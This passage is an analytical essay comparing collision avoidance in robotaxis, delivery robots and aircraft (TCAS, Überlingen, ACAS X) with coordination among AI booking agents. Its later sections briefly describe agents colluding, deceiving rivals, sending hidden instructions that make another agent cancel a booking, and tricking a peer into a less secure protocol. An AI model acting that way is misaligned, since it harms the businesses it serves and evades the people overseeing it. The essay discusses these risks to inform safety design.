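In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Most of the incidents behind the ban involved cars driving into closed construction zones, but in one, a Waymo failed to understand another driver. It tried to pass a highway patrol car that was running a *traffic break*, in which a police car holds back all the traffic behind it. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles as calling the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

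On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls were software updates, so the cars stayed in service. Waymo called them "standard steps" in its approach to safety, in a statement quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

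A police officer's hand signal overrides the traffic light, so a driverless car has to recognise that a person in the road is giving it an order and keep obeying when the light turns green. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told The Austin Chronicle that the cars were complying more with traffic signals than with officers. His account doesn't establish whether the software missed the gesture or detected it and gave the light more weight.

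### Delivery robots and the people who go round them

Delivery robots on pavements are light and slow, so a collision with one is less dangerous than a collision with a car, but they can still put people at risk by stopping in the way. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship robot standing on the kerb ramp she needed. She was still in the road, and her time to cross was running out. The university paused the robots' trial after she made the incident public.

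A pedestrian may step onto the kerb to let a delivery robot pass and then forget about it. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) used video recordings to study these small adjustments. It found that delivery robots get through partly because people on the street let them pass, often while hardly paying attention to them. A company that counts completed deliveries will credit the robot with such a trip, although passers-by did some of the avoiding. Wheelchair users and people with prams or poor eyesight can't always move out of the way.

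Drivers have to make similar adjustments for hesitant cars. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) analysed uploaded videos of Waymos and of Teslas running Tesla's self-driving software. Some of the cars did not yield when they should have. Others did not go when another road user had yielded to them, which leaves the human driver to guess whether the car is still waiting or about to move. The clips show how such misunderstandings develop, but not how often they occur, because people tend to upload unusual encounters.

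### Taking advantage of a car that yields

A car that always yields may also encourage people to push in front of it. Adam Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver can't be sure the driver has seen her or is willing to stop. If she knows a driverless car will stop, she can step out whenever she likes. Millard-Ball expects this to slow driverless cars down in busy cities.

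Let *p* be the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the car won't stop, *g* the value to her of not having to wait, and *h* the harm to her if the car hits her. On this simple view, stepping out pays if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *ph*

If the harm is a million times the gain, *p* has to be below about one in a million. Most people wouldn't trust an unknown human driver that much, but they might trust a machine with a reputation for caution.

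A pedestrian who expects a car to stop for her may be wrong, because even a car that always brakes can't always stop in time. At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs 11.25 metres to stop. If she steps out 8 metres in front of it, it hits her at about 7 metres per second.

Reports describe people provoking driverless cars. In *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, Herger (2026) describes someone provoking a Cybercab and recalls that Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people jumping in front of autonomous cars to test them. In the headline of *PSA* (2026), CarScoops warns readers not to play chicken with a Cybercab. Motor1 reports that a group in Austin surrounded a Waymo and tried to force their way in, blocking traffic for nearly 20 minutes until the police intervened.

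These incidents are pranks and harassment, so they are little evidence for or against Millard-Ball's prediction that ordinary pedestrians will cross a bit sooner because they expect the car to stop. A proper test would compare the gaps people accept when crossing in front of driverless and human-driven cars on the same street, ideally over several years, since people need time to learn how the cars behave.

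Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that Waymo's cars, once known for "achingly cautious behavior", now make illegal U-turns and accelerate hard the moment a light turns green. She describes two Waymos zigzagging through a two-lane tunnel, changing lanes at the same time.

Assertive driving helps most while the other road user is still deciding whether to go. When a car moves off promptly at a four-way stop, the driver opposite sees that it is going and waits. Assertiveness helps much less once a pedestrian has stepped out, because the car then has to brake. A pedestrian who knows this can treat the car's edging forward as a bluff.

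The change also carries a risk. People who learned under the old policy that a Waymo always waits may step out in front of one that no longer does, because they have not yet adjusted to the new policy. Among robotaxis, assertiveness only works if the other car is less assertive. In the Austin video, the Waymo edged forward, but this apparently did nothing to clear the street.

### Crash rates

Waymo's crash record looks far better than viral videos of its cars might suggest. Alvarez cites company data showing that the cars had 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. An earlier study by Waymo researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found that the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists.

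The company made both comparisons, and they depend on choosing human drivers who drive on similar roads. But a gap this large would be hard to explain by that choice alone. The gap is good evidence that the cars rarely injure people, including those who behave unpredictably.

A low crash rate is not evidence that robotaxis cooperate well. Crash counts leave out two cars that wait for each other for ten minutes, or a car that holds up an ambulance, even if the delay harms the patient.

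An average per mile also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. If a thousand cars each stall once a year, the stalls are a nuisance when they are spread across the year, but they can block much of a city when they all happen on the same evening.

### How often such encounters go wrong

Videos and news reports show failures but not the encounters that went smoothly. Suppose bystanders post ten videos of standoffs between robotaxis in a month. That is one failure in 100 meetings if the cars met 1,000 times on narrow streets that month, but one in 10,000 if they met 100,000 times. If the number of videos doubles the next year, the software may have got worse, or there may be more cars or more people filming them.

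Official counts often have the same gap. In November 2025, Austin's school district complained that Waymos had passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year, once just after a pupil had crossed in front. Nineteen is clearly too many for a manoeuvre that can kill a child. But without knowing how often Waymos waited for a stopped bus, we can't calculate a failure rate or compare it with that of human drivers, who also pass stopped buses.

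The San Francisco power cut is a partial exception. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, and the city cites nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, roughly one for every four or five crossings. The two counts don't match exactly, since a car may have stalled in a queue between junctions, and a car that stalled at a light may have crossed it later. Even so, they show that long stops were common during the outage, which videos alone could not have established. Waymo's logs evidently allow such counts, but at the March hearing its representatives declined to disclose how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

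## Aircraft that agree on who climbs and who descends

When two airliners are on a collision course, their computers exchange messages so that one plane climbs while the other descends, and the rules require pilots to follow the computers' advice. ORCA robots instead coordinate without exchanging messages, by all making the same calculation.

The equipment is the *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, TCAS II, a last resort for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Work on such systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, some early designs that didn't rely on cooperation between aircraft proved impractical. A major reason was that two aircraft need a reliable radio link to choose compatible manoeuvres.

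### From a radio signal to an order

TCAS sends out a radio signal once a second. *Transponders*, devices on nearby aircraft that answer such signals automatically, reply with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay of its reply. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

The computer then estimates the time to closest approach, called *tau*, by dividing the distance by the closing speed. If two airliners fly straight toward each other, each at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by one nautical mile every four seconds, so at 12 nautical miles tau is 48 seconds. A similar calculation gives the time until they reach the same altitude. Tau works poorly when aircraft drift together slowly. At 1 nautical mile and a closing speed of 20 knots, tau is still three minutes, so TCAS also has fixed limits for distance and altitude.

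Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory* when tau falls to 48 seconds. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but keep to their assigned course. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb, climb".

*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how the computer chooses between a climb and a descent. It projects the other aircraft's path in a straight line and compares that path with its own aircraft's path in a climb and in a descent. In both cases it assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of *g* to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It usually chooses the direction that gives more separation, although it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It never advises a turn, because its bearing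 measurements are too rough to choose between left and right.

In 35 seconds, a pilot in level flight who responds as modelled climbs or descends about 710 feet. At this altitude the system is designed to provide at least 600 feet of separation, so one aircraft's manoeuvre is enough if the other stays level. If they manoeuvre in opposite directions, their separation increases by about 1,420 feet, but if both climb or both descend by the same amount, they gain no separation. The two aircraft therefore only need to agree on which one climbs and which one descends.

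### How the computers settle it

Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other. If its computer selects a climb, it sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to downward advisories. The second computer checks for this message before choosing. Each aircraft repeats its message every second until the advisory ends.

Occasionally both aircraft detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. Each has a unique 24-bit transponder address, and the one with the higher address reverses its choice. The rule is arbitrary, but it always breaks the tie, because even two aircraft in perfectly symmetric positions have different addresses.

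### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing everyone on both aircraft. Both had TCAS, which worked as designed. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs the events almost to the second.

The aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet, controlled from Zurich. One controller was working at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call Zurich but could not get through.

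Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. As he finished speaking, TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev and an advisory to descend to the Boeing. The Tupolev's crew had just begun their descent. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out the "climb" advisory, and the pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down". The controller did not know about the advisories and repeated his instruction.

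The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and descended too. They reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the message while another aircraft was calling at his second workstation.

Either the TCAS advisories or the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if nobody had acted on the other. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended below it. The combination killed 71 people, because "descend" was the right advice for the Boeing only if the Tupolev did not descend as well.

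The messages between the two aircraft could not reveal that the Tupolev's pilots were flying opposite to the direction their computer had selected. The Boeing's computer received only that selection.

TCAS could already reverse an advisory when an encounter was going wrong, but only the aircraft with the lower address, here the Tupolev, could start a reversal. As Kuchar and Drumm explain, the Tupolev's computer kept calculating as if the pilots were about to climb, so the separation looked adequate until the last few seconds. Giving the Boeing the lower address would probably not have helped, because the logic also required the aircraft to be at least 100 feet apart in altitude, and during the descent they never were.

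Eurocontrol estimated that the same problem, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory and no reversal followed, happened more than fifty times a year in Europe. It expected these encounters to cause a collision about once every four years.

### New rules and new logic

Before the accident, the rules conflicted on whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's operations manual gave the highest priority to air traffic control. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority.

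In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Both are now standard. The FAA tells pilots to follow an advisory over a conflicting instruction from a controller, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) states that pilots must obey at once, even against air traffic control instructions. US controllers must not contradict an advisory once they hear that a crew is following it.

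Engineers also changed the logic. They had developed an early version of the change before the accident, and Eurocontrol's simulations showed that it would have triggered a reversal at Überlingen. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), an MIT research centre that helped to test TCAS, dates the revised proposal to 2004. With this revision, the computer checks whether its own aircraft is moving as advised and, if it isn't, bases its predictions on the actual vertical speed. The revision also drops the 100-foot condition. When one crew doesn't follow its advice, the other crew can therefore be told to change direction. At Überlingen, the crew of the Tupolev would have been told to descend, which they were already doing, and the crew of the Boeing to climb.

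The revision became part of TCAS version 7.1, whose standard dates from June 2008. Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster. European rules later required this version on larger turbine-powered aeroplanes, according to an EU regulation on EUR-Lex.

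### What pilots do with the advice

Lincoln Laboratory monitored advisories around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006. Only 13 per cent of pilots' responses to climb advisories were as prompt and strong as the designers had assumed. In 63 per cent, the pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly. In 24 per cent they moved in the opposite direction, and Kuchar and Drumm believe that some of these pilots could see the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. Controllers around Boston often let pilots keep their own distance by sight in good weather, so pilots elsewhere may disobey less often.

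In a more recent European study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data to examine 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They scored each response in two ways, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises the results.

| Scoring method | Time after advisory | Flown as required | Opposite direction |
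|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 seconds | 38% | 34% |
| A | 12 seconds | 55% | 17% |
| B | 8 seconds | 55% | 1% |
| B | 12 seconds | 54% | 1% |

Method A uses only the vertical speed. A pilot who is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when told to descend will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds later, even if she reacts exactly as the designers assumed, so Method A can count her as disobeying. Method B accounts for the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. It probably gives a better estimate of how often pilots choose the wrong direction, although the summary calls for flight-recorder data to settle the question. By either method, pilots flew little more than half of the advisories correctly.

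Even so, TCAS prevents most collisions. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, estimate that it reduces the risk by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better. This is partly because one aircraft's manoeuvre can be enough to avoid a collision, so a crew that does nothing is much less dangerous than one that goes the wrong way.

### ACAS X and the uncertain pilot

TCAS II plans for a pilot who starts to respond after exactly five seconds. Its successor, ACAS X, allows for many possible responses. In the research that led to it, engineers treated an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a series of situations in which each action can lead to several next situations, each with a known probability. For every situation *s* and advisory *a*, a computer calculates the expected cost before the system ever flies:

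*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

The immediate cost *c* is very high for a near-collision and low for disturbing the pilots or reversing an advisory. *P* is the probability that the situation one step later will be *s*′, and the minimum is over the advisories *a*′ available then. At each step in flight, the system looks up the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

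The pilot's behaviour is part of *P*. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance of starting in any given second. The average delay is then five seconds, as in TCAS II, but about 16 per cent of pilots have still not started after ten. An advisory that is safe only if the pilot reacts promptly therefore has a high expected cost. Because *s* includes the aircraft's current vertical speed, each new look-up reflects what the pilots have actually done.

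A single probability for all pilots can still mislead. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, criticise the response models then used in simulations for treating all encounters alike. Such models can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond, perhaps because a controller has just given them the opposite order.

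ACAS X is now an approved alternative to TCAS II, but airlines don't have to adopt it. ICAO ratified the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in November 2022, and commercial aircraft already use it, according to a commentary published by the International Federation of Airworthiness. The European regulator, EASA, considers ACAS Xa the only variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS version 7.1 in European airspace. Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that larger aircraft in the EU have been allowed to carry either system since 10 March 2025.

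### Why agreement was possible

Aircraft rarely meet more than one threat at a time. In over nine million flight hours, Michalski and Drozdowski found no advisory that involved several threats at once. Two aircraft can coordinate with a message that means "up" or "down", but when three meet at the same altitude, one may have to fly between the other two. TCAS has logic for such cases, but the FAA warns that it may not achieve the intended separation from every aircraft.

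Controllers also normally keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or three to five miles apart horizontally. A pilot who follows an advisory should typically need to leave the assigned altitude by only 300 to 500 feet, so a third aircraft is seldom in the way. In the early 1990s, pilots often strayed further than expected, which disrupted air traffic control seriously enough that the designers revised the logic.

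Certified equipment ensures that messages mean the same thing in every aircraft. For ACAS X, EUROCAE (2023), a European standards body, describes a published algorithm that manufacturers can write in any programming language as long as it produces the intended output. Robotaxi companies share no such protocol. Aircraft don't always coordinate either. In the European data, 84 per cent of encounters produced an advisory in only one of the two aircraft, so there was nothing to coordinate. Near Boston in April 2005, an aircraft with TCAS followed an order to descend just as one without it also descended, probably to avoid the first. The order was reversed too late to help, and the aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 0.3 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

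Finally, ICAO sets one worldwide standard but relies on national authorities to put it into law. In 2002, Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the Tupolev carried it because European airspace required it. A worldwide standard is also slow to change. An early form of the improved reversal logic existed before the Überlingen collision, but version 7.1 did not become mandatory in Europe until 2015.

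## How far the comparison with AI agents holds

AI agents that book, buy and schedule over the internet do not yet have a standard like the one aircraft use to agree which of them will climb.

Suppose two haulage companies, A and B, deliver to a warehouse with a single unloading dock. Each uses an AI agent from a different software company to book hourly slots for its lorries. The agents collide if they request the same slot within the same minute, in which case the booking site rejects both requests and both agents have to try again. For now, assume that either company's lorry could unload at 9 or at 10, so the agents only need to choose different hours.

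### The four assumptions at the loading dock

A robot may assume that everyone else keeps their course. Developers make a similar assumption when they test an agent only against fixed partners, such as a log of last month's bookings. If B's agent books the next day's slots at 6 p.m. in the log, A's agent can learn to book at 5.59 and will get its first choice in every test. After the launch, B's agent starts losing slots and moves to 5.58. This is a policy-induced shift, and it can continue until both agents book weeks ahead, before anyone knows when the lorries will arrive.

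In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation. They recommend testing each agent against a wide range of partners, including hostile ones. As with simulated pedestrians, the results will still depend on which partners the testers think of.

For AI agents, reciprocity becomes the assumption that other agents run the same model or protocol. Two ORCA robots benefit from sharing a rule because it gives them opposite changes of velocity. But two copies of one booking agent may make the same choice, so both request 9 o'clock, both fail, and both request 10 o'clock. If each picks one of these two hours at random, they clash half the time, and about 3 per cent of pairs are still clashing after five attempts. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) nevertheless favours randomising over language-model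 reasoning where overloading a shared resource is dangerous. A rule like TCAS's, which would compare the two agents' registration numbers, would settle the clash at once, but both agents would need to have it.

A shared protocol need not include such a rule. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies exchange messages. *Coral Protocol* (2025), which presents a rival system, points out that A2A standardises the messaging but not what the messages mean or how agents should coordinate. A TCAS message limits the other aircraft to one direction, up or down. But if A's agent writes that it would prefer 9 o'clock, B's agent still has to work out what to do.

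AI agents can do something similar to joint prediction by modeling how others will respond to their requests. A's agent might request 9 because it expects B's agent to then take 10. If B's agent also requests 9, expecting A's agent to take 10, they clash. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents derived from the same base model may be able to reason about each other more easily. For instance, A's agent could run its own model with B's likely instructions to predict what B's agent will do. This would help if A's agent guessed B's model and instructions correctly, but would mislead it otherwise.

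Finally, developers can design for hostile behaviour. B's agent might book every slot in the day, like the AI assistant imagined by Hammond and colleagues that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. It might also send a message with hidden instructions that make A's agent cancel its booking. An agent that ignores all messages is safe from hidden instructions but can no longer agree to a swap, which is another form of the freezing robot problem. A robot can also rely on a pedestrian's top speed, but nothing limits how many slots B's agent can book in a second unless the site sets a limit.

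### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same, or nearly the same, objective fail to act together. Two self-driving cars on one road are an example, because a crash would harm both far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either. The two booking agents are another, as long as neither company minds which hour it gets. The work on passing sides, oscillation and deadlock is mostly about this failure.

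*Conflict* arises between agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. If both lorries carry fresh fish and need the 9 o'clock slot, their agents have similar aims but not a shared one, because only one can get the slot. This becomes a conflict if, for example, both agents book spare slots as insurance and the dock stands empty while other lorries wait, but not merely because one company is disappointed. Collision avoidance covers mild cases, as when two drivers meet on a single-lane street and each would rather the other reversed.

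*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. If the warehouse auctions its popular slots, the agents might learn not to outbid each other. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Collision avoidance offers almost no help here, because colluding agents already coordinate very well.

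The taxonomy also has seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures.

| Risk factor | At the dock | Nearest counterpart in collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Only B's agent has data on how urgent B's load is | A pedestrian's destination is hidden from the robot |
| Network effects | Agents built on one model make the same mistake | Many Waymos stall in one power cut |
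| Selection pressures | Companies keep the agents that win the most slots | Training among people who yield rewards pushing through |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents book earlier and earlier | Oscillation, or safety margins that keep growing |
| Commitment and trust | B's agent promises a later swap and may not deliver | A driver waves another through, then goes first |
| Emergent agency | The agents together shut out a newcomer, though nobody designed them to | Pedestrians form lanes without planning to |
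| Multi-agent security | A message carries hidden instructions | People step out to make a driverless car stop |

Some of these counterparts are loose. Pedestrian lanes, for example, are harmless and have no goal. The mathematics of destabilising dynamics carries over best. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing bots on Amazon that kept reacting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Suppose one bot always charges 1 per cent less than the second, and the second always charges 20 per cent more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by about 1.19, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 76 rounds. A robot's safety margin grows in the same way when its gain is above 1.

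The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but think conflict and collusion may get worse. If they are right, the lessons of collision avoidance are mainly about miscoordination, the problem most likely to diminish. Those lessons should stay useful longest where agents must act too quickly to communicate.

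### Agents with opposed aims

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that companies competing for a slot care which agreement they get. People in a corridor all want to avoid a collision, and almost any agreement about which side to pass on will satisfy them.

Suppose B holds the 9 o'clock slot, which would be worth £80 to A. Giving it up would cost B anything from £0 to £100, with every amount equally likely, and only B's agent has the figure. A's agent makes a single offer of *x* pounds. B's agent accepts if the offer exceeds B's cost, which has a probability of *x*/100, and A is then left with a gain of 80 − *x*. A's average gain is therefore

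*x*(80 − *x*)/100

which is largest at *x* = 40. The swap goes through 40 per cent of the time, although there is a price that would benefit both companies in 80 per cent of cases. Half of the worthwhile swaps fail even though neither agent has made a mistake. Hammond and colleagues attribute such failures to strategic incentives and doubt that more capable AI will remove them by default.

The comparison remains close for agents that work for one company, but between competitors it holds only for outcomes that both want to avoid, such as the double request.

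### What an agent can observe

An ORCA robot can correct for a partner that does nothing to avoid a collision because it can measure other agents' positions and velocities many times a second, and physical bodies move continuously. But a booking happens in a single step, so A's agent sees nothing until B's agent sends its request, and by then the slot is gone.

In the traffic simulated in *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), small differences between cars driven by language models grew into instability of the whole stream. According to the paper, this can be expected elsewhere only if the models' outputs feed into continuous physical motion, safety responses such as braking are nonlinear, and disturbances grow faster than they die out. Warehouse robots could meet these conditions, but a booking site doesn't because its models' outputs don't control physical motion.

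The site could make up for some of this by holding each request provisionally for a minute before making it final, which would give the other agent time to react. Software can also be more open than a pedestrian, since one agent could in principle read another's code or run it in a simulation. Hammond and colleagues note that such mutual transparency has no practical applications yet. Hidden intentions weaken the comparison less than opposed aims do, because the site's designer can partly compensate for them.

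### Agents that can talk

Agents with the same objective can solve most coordination problems by talking. One announces what it will do and the others adjust their plans to suit, and none of them has a reason to lie. In *Distributed AI Agents for Cognitive Underwater Robot Autonomy* (2025), two AI agents steering underwater vehicles negotiated a collision-free path in all 40 trials.

At the dock, B's agent could claim that every load is about to spoil. If it can make such claims freely and nobody can check them, A's agent has little reason to believe them, even when they are true. The robots in *FACA* avoided this problem only because Singh and Chandra assumed that they would report honestly. Being able to talk therefore makes miscoordination easier to solve for AI agents than for robots and pedestrians, but it also lets them deceive each other when their interests conflict.

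### Copies that make the same mistake

Similarity between AI agents helps when they need a common convention and hurts when one is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

If *n* agents make equally large errors and each pair of errors has the correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging those of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 for agents running the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent ones. If the warehouse asked ten such agents whether a delivery was really urgent, it would get little more than one opinion.

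Buying agents from several companies helps only a little. With different models the correlation was 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models' errors were more correlated. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

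This weakens the case for making all agents alike so that they can rely on each other. The comparison with robots is hardly affected, because robotaxis can fail together too, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

### When stopping is not safe

A slow robot can usually stop without doing harm. But suppose A's agent is moving a lorry's slot from 9 to 10. If it cancels the old slot and then stops, the lorry has no slot. If it books the new slot first and then stops, A holds two slots and nobody else can use the spare one.

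The second order is safer for A, just as a robot is safer if it always keeps enough room to brake. But if every agent always holds a spare slot, the dock can serve only half as many lorries. A rule that is safe for each agent can therefore be bad for all of them, as happened when the Waymos stopped to ask for help.

The site may be better able to stop everyone at once. In the 2010 flash crash, when US shares lost about $1 trillion within 15 minutes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one stock-index futures contract for everyone for five seconds. The warehouse could likewise suspend all bookings if it first completed or cancelled every half-finished change. Passive safety therefore needs more adjustment for software than for robots.

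### A safety filter for AI agents

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose applying a method from robotics to AI systems that interact with people. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot suggests microwaving the kernels in a bowl. The advice does no immediate harm, but the child may pick a metal bowl. They compare this to a car that speeds up towards stopped traffic and enters an inevitable collision state.

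Their *safety filter* checks every action that the AI system proposes. A *safety monitor* works out whether a cautious *fallback policy* could still prevent harm after that action, whatever the person does within stated limits. If it couldn't, the filter substitutes a safer action. In the ideal version, the monitor uses the value

*V*(*z*) = max min min *ℓ*(*zₜ*)

where *z* is the AI system's internal representation of the situation and *ℓ* measures how far that situation is from harm. The maximum is over the AI system's policies, the first minimum is over the person's possible behaviour, and the second is over all future times. A situation is safe if *V* is at least zero. Bajcsy and Fisac call the imagined person who always does the worst permitted thing a "virtual adversary".

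They prove that an AI system that starts in a situation the monitor correctly judges safe will never enter one it classes as harmful, as long as people stay within the limits. At the dock, A's agent might propose to cancel the 9 o'clock slot of a refrigerated lorry. The monitor would check whether the lorry could still unload in time if rivals immediately took every other slot. If not, the agent would have to keep the slot until it had another.

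Setting the limits is difficult because a pedestrian has a top speed, but there is no obvious equivalent for what a person might type or a rival agent might do. If the limits are too wide, the filter blocks nearly everything, and if they are too narrow, people will often exceed them and the guarantee will no longer apply. Bajcsy and Fisac reply that generative models can predict which responses are plausible, and will do so better as they improve. They concede that the result will probably be a statistical assurance, which would still allow rare disasters.

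*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) casts some doubt on this reply. Its theoretical results suggest that safe behaviour is fundamentally harder to carry over to new tasks than ability. A learned filter might therefore fail on a task that the agent it guards can still perform.

The proposal also covers one person and one AI system. If A's and B's agents each had a filter that treated the other as an adversary, they would be safe but could deadlock, with neither releasing its slot first to begin a swap that would help both.

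*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) has since applied safety filters to AI agents. It criticises most existing guardrails for detecting danger without specifying what the agent should do next. In the dock example, an agent that had already cancelled its slot would need to get another, and refusing to continue would not achieve that.

### Traffic lights for AI agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare most AI safety work to driver training, because it tries to improve each agent's behaviour. They argue that agents also need shared systems outside themselves that shape how they interact, as traffic lights and roundabouts do for drivers.

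At the dock, each agent could have an ID linked to the company responsible for it, so that B could be held accountable for false claims about its cargo. A *commitment device* could hold a payment from B and release it only after B gave up the promised slot. A *rollback* could undo a mistaken booking, but it could not recover a load that had already spoiled. Unlike ORCA, these tools also address conflict, since they can penalize broken promises.

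Parts of this infrastructure exist. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists several established ways to check an agent's identity, but finds that any legal controls in the software coordinating agents depend on how each developer builds it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes several separate protocols for agents, including A2A, and cites a working group that names the lack of standard protocols as a main challenge.

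A shared protocol may be of little use until others adopt it, and booking agents have no regulator like the one that made TCAS mandatory. Chan and colleagues expect large platforms to drive adoption, and the warehouse could refuse bookings from agents without an ID. Chan and colleagues add that rollbacks and human oversight help even if few companies use them.

Wide adoption can also lock in a bad design. The internet's routing system lets any network claim to have a route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally made it unreachable worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have still been slow to adopt a version that checks such claims.

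Collusion is a harder problem, because a device that enforces a fair swap can also enforce an agreement not to outbid each other. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperation between agents may harm outsiders. Agent IDs would help the warehouse operator trace such an agreement, but only once the operator suspected one.

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that when agents can negotiate how they will communicate, a hostile one may persuade another to accept a less secure format by falsely claiming that compatibility requires it. TCAS avoids this risk because aircraft cannot renegotiate the meaning of its messages. A booking site could also allow only a short list of messages, but its agents could then make only the kinds of deal that its designers had foreseen.

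## Experiments with AI agents that must coordinate

Software agents that learn together can coordinate very well with each other but badly with other partners. Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by *self-play*, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself, worked well together but much worse with human partners. An agent that had practised with a model of human players did better with people.

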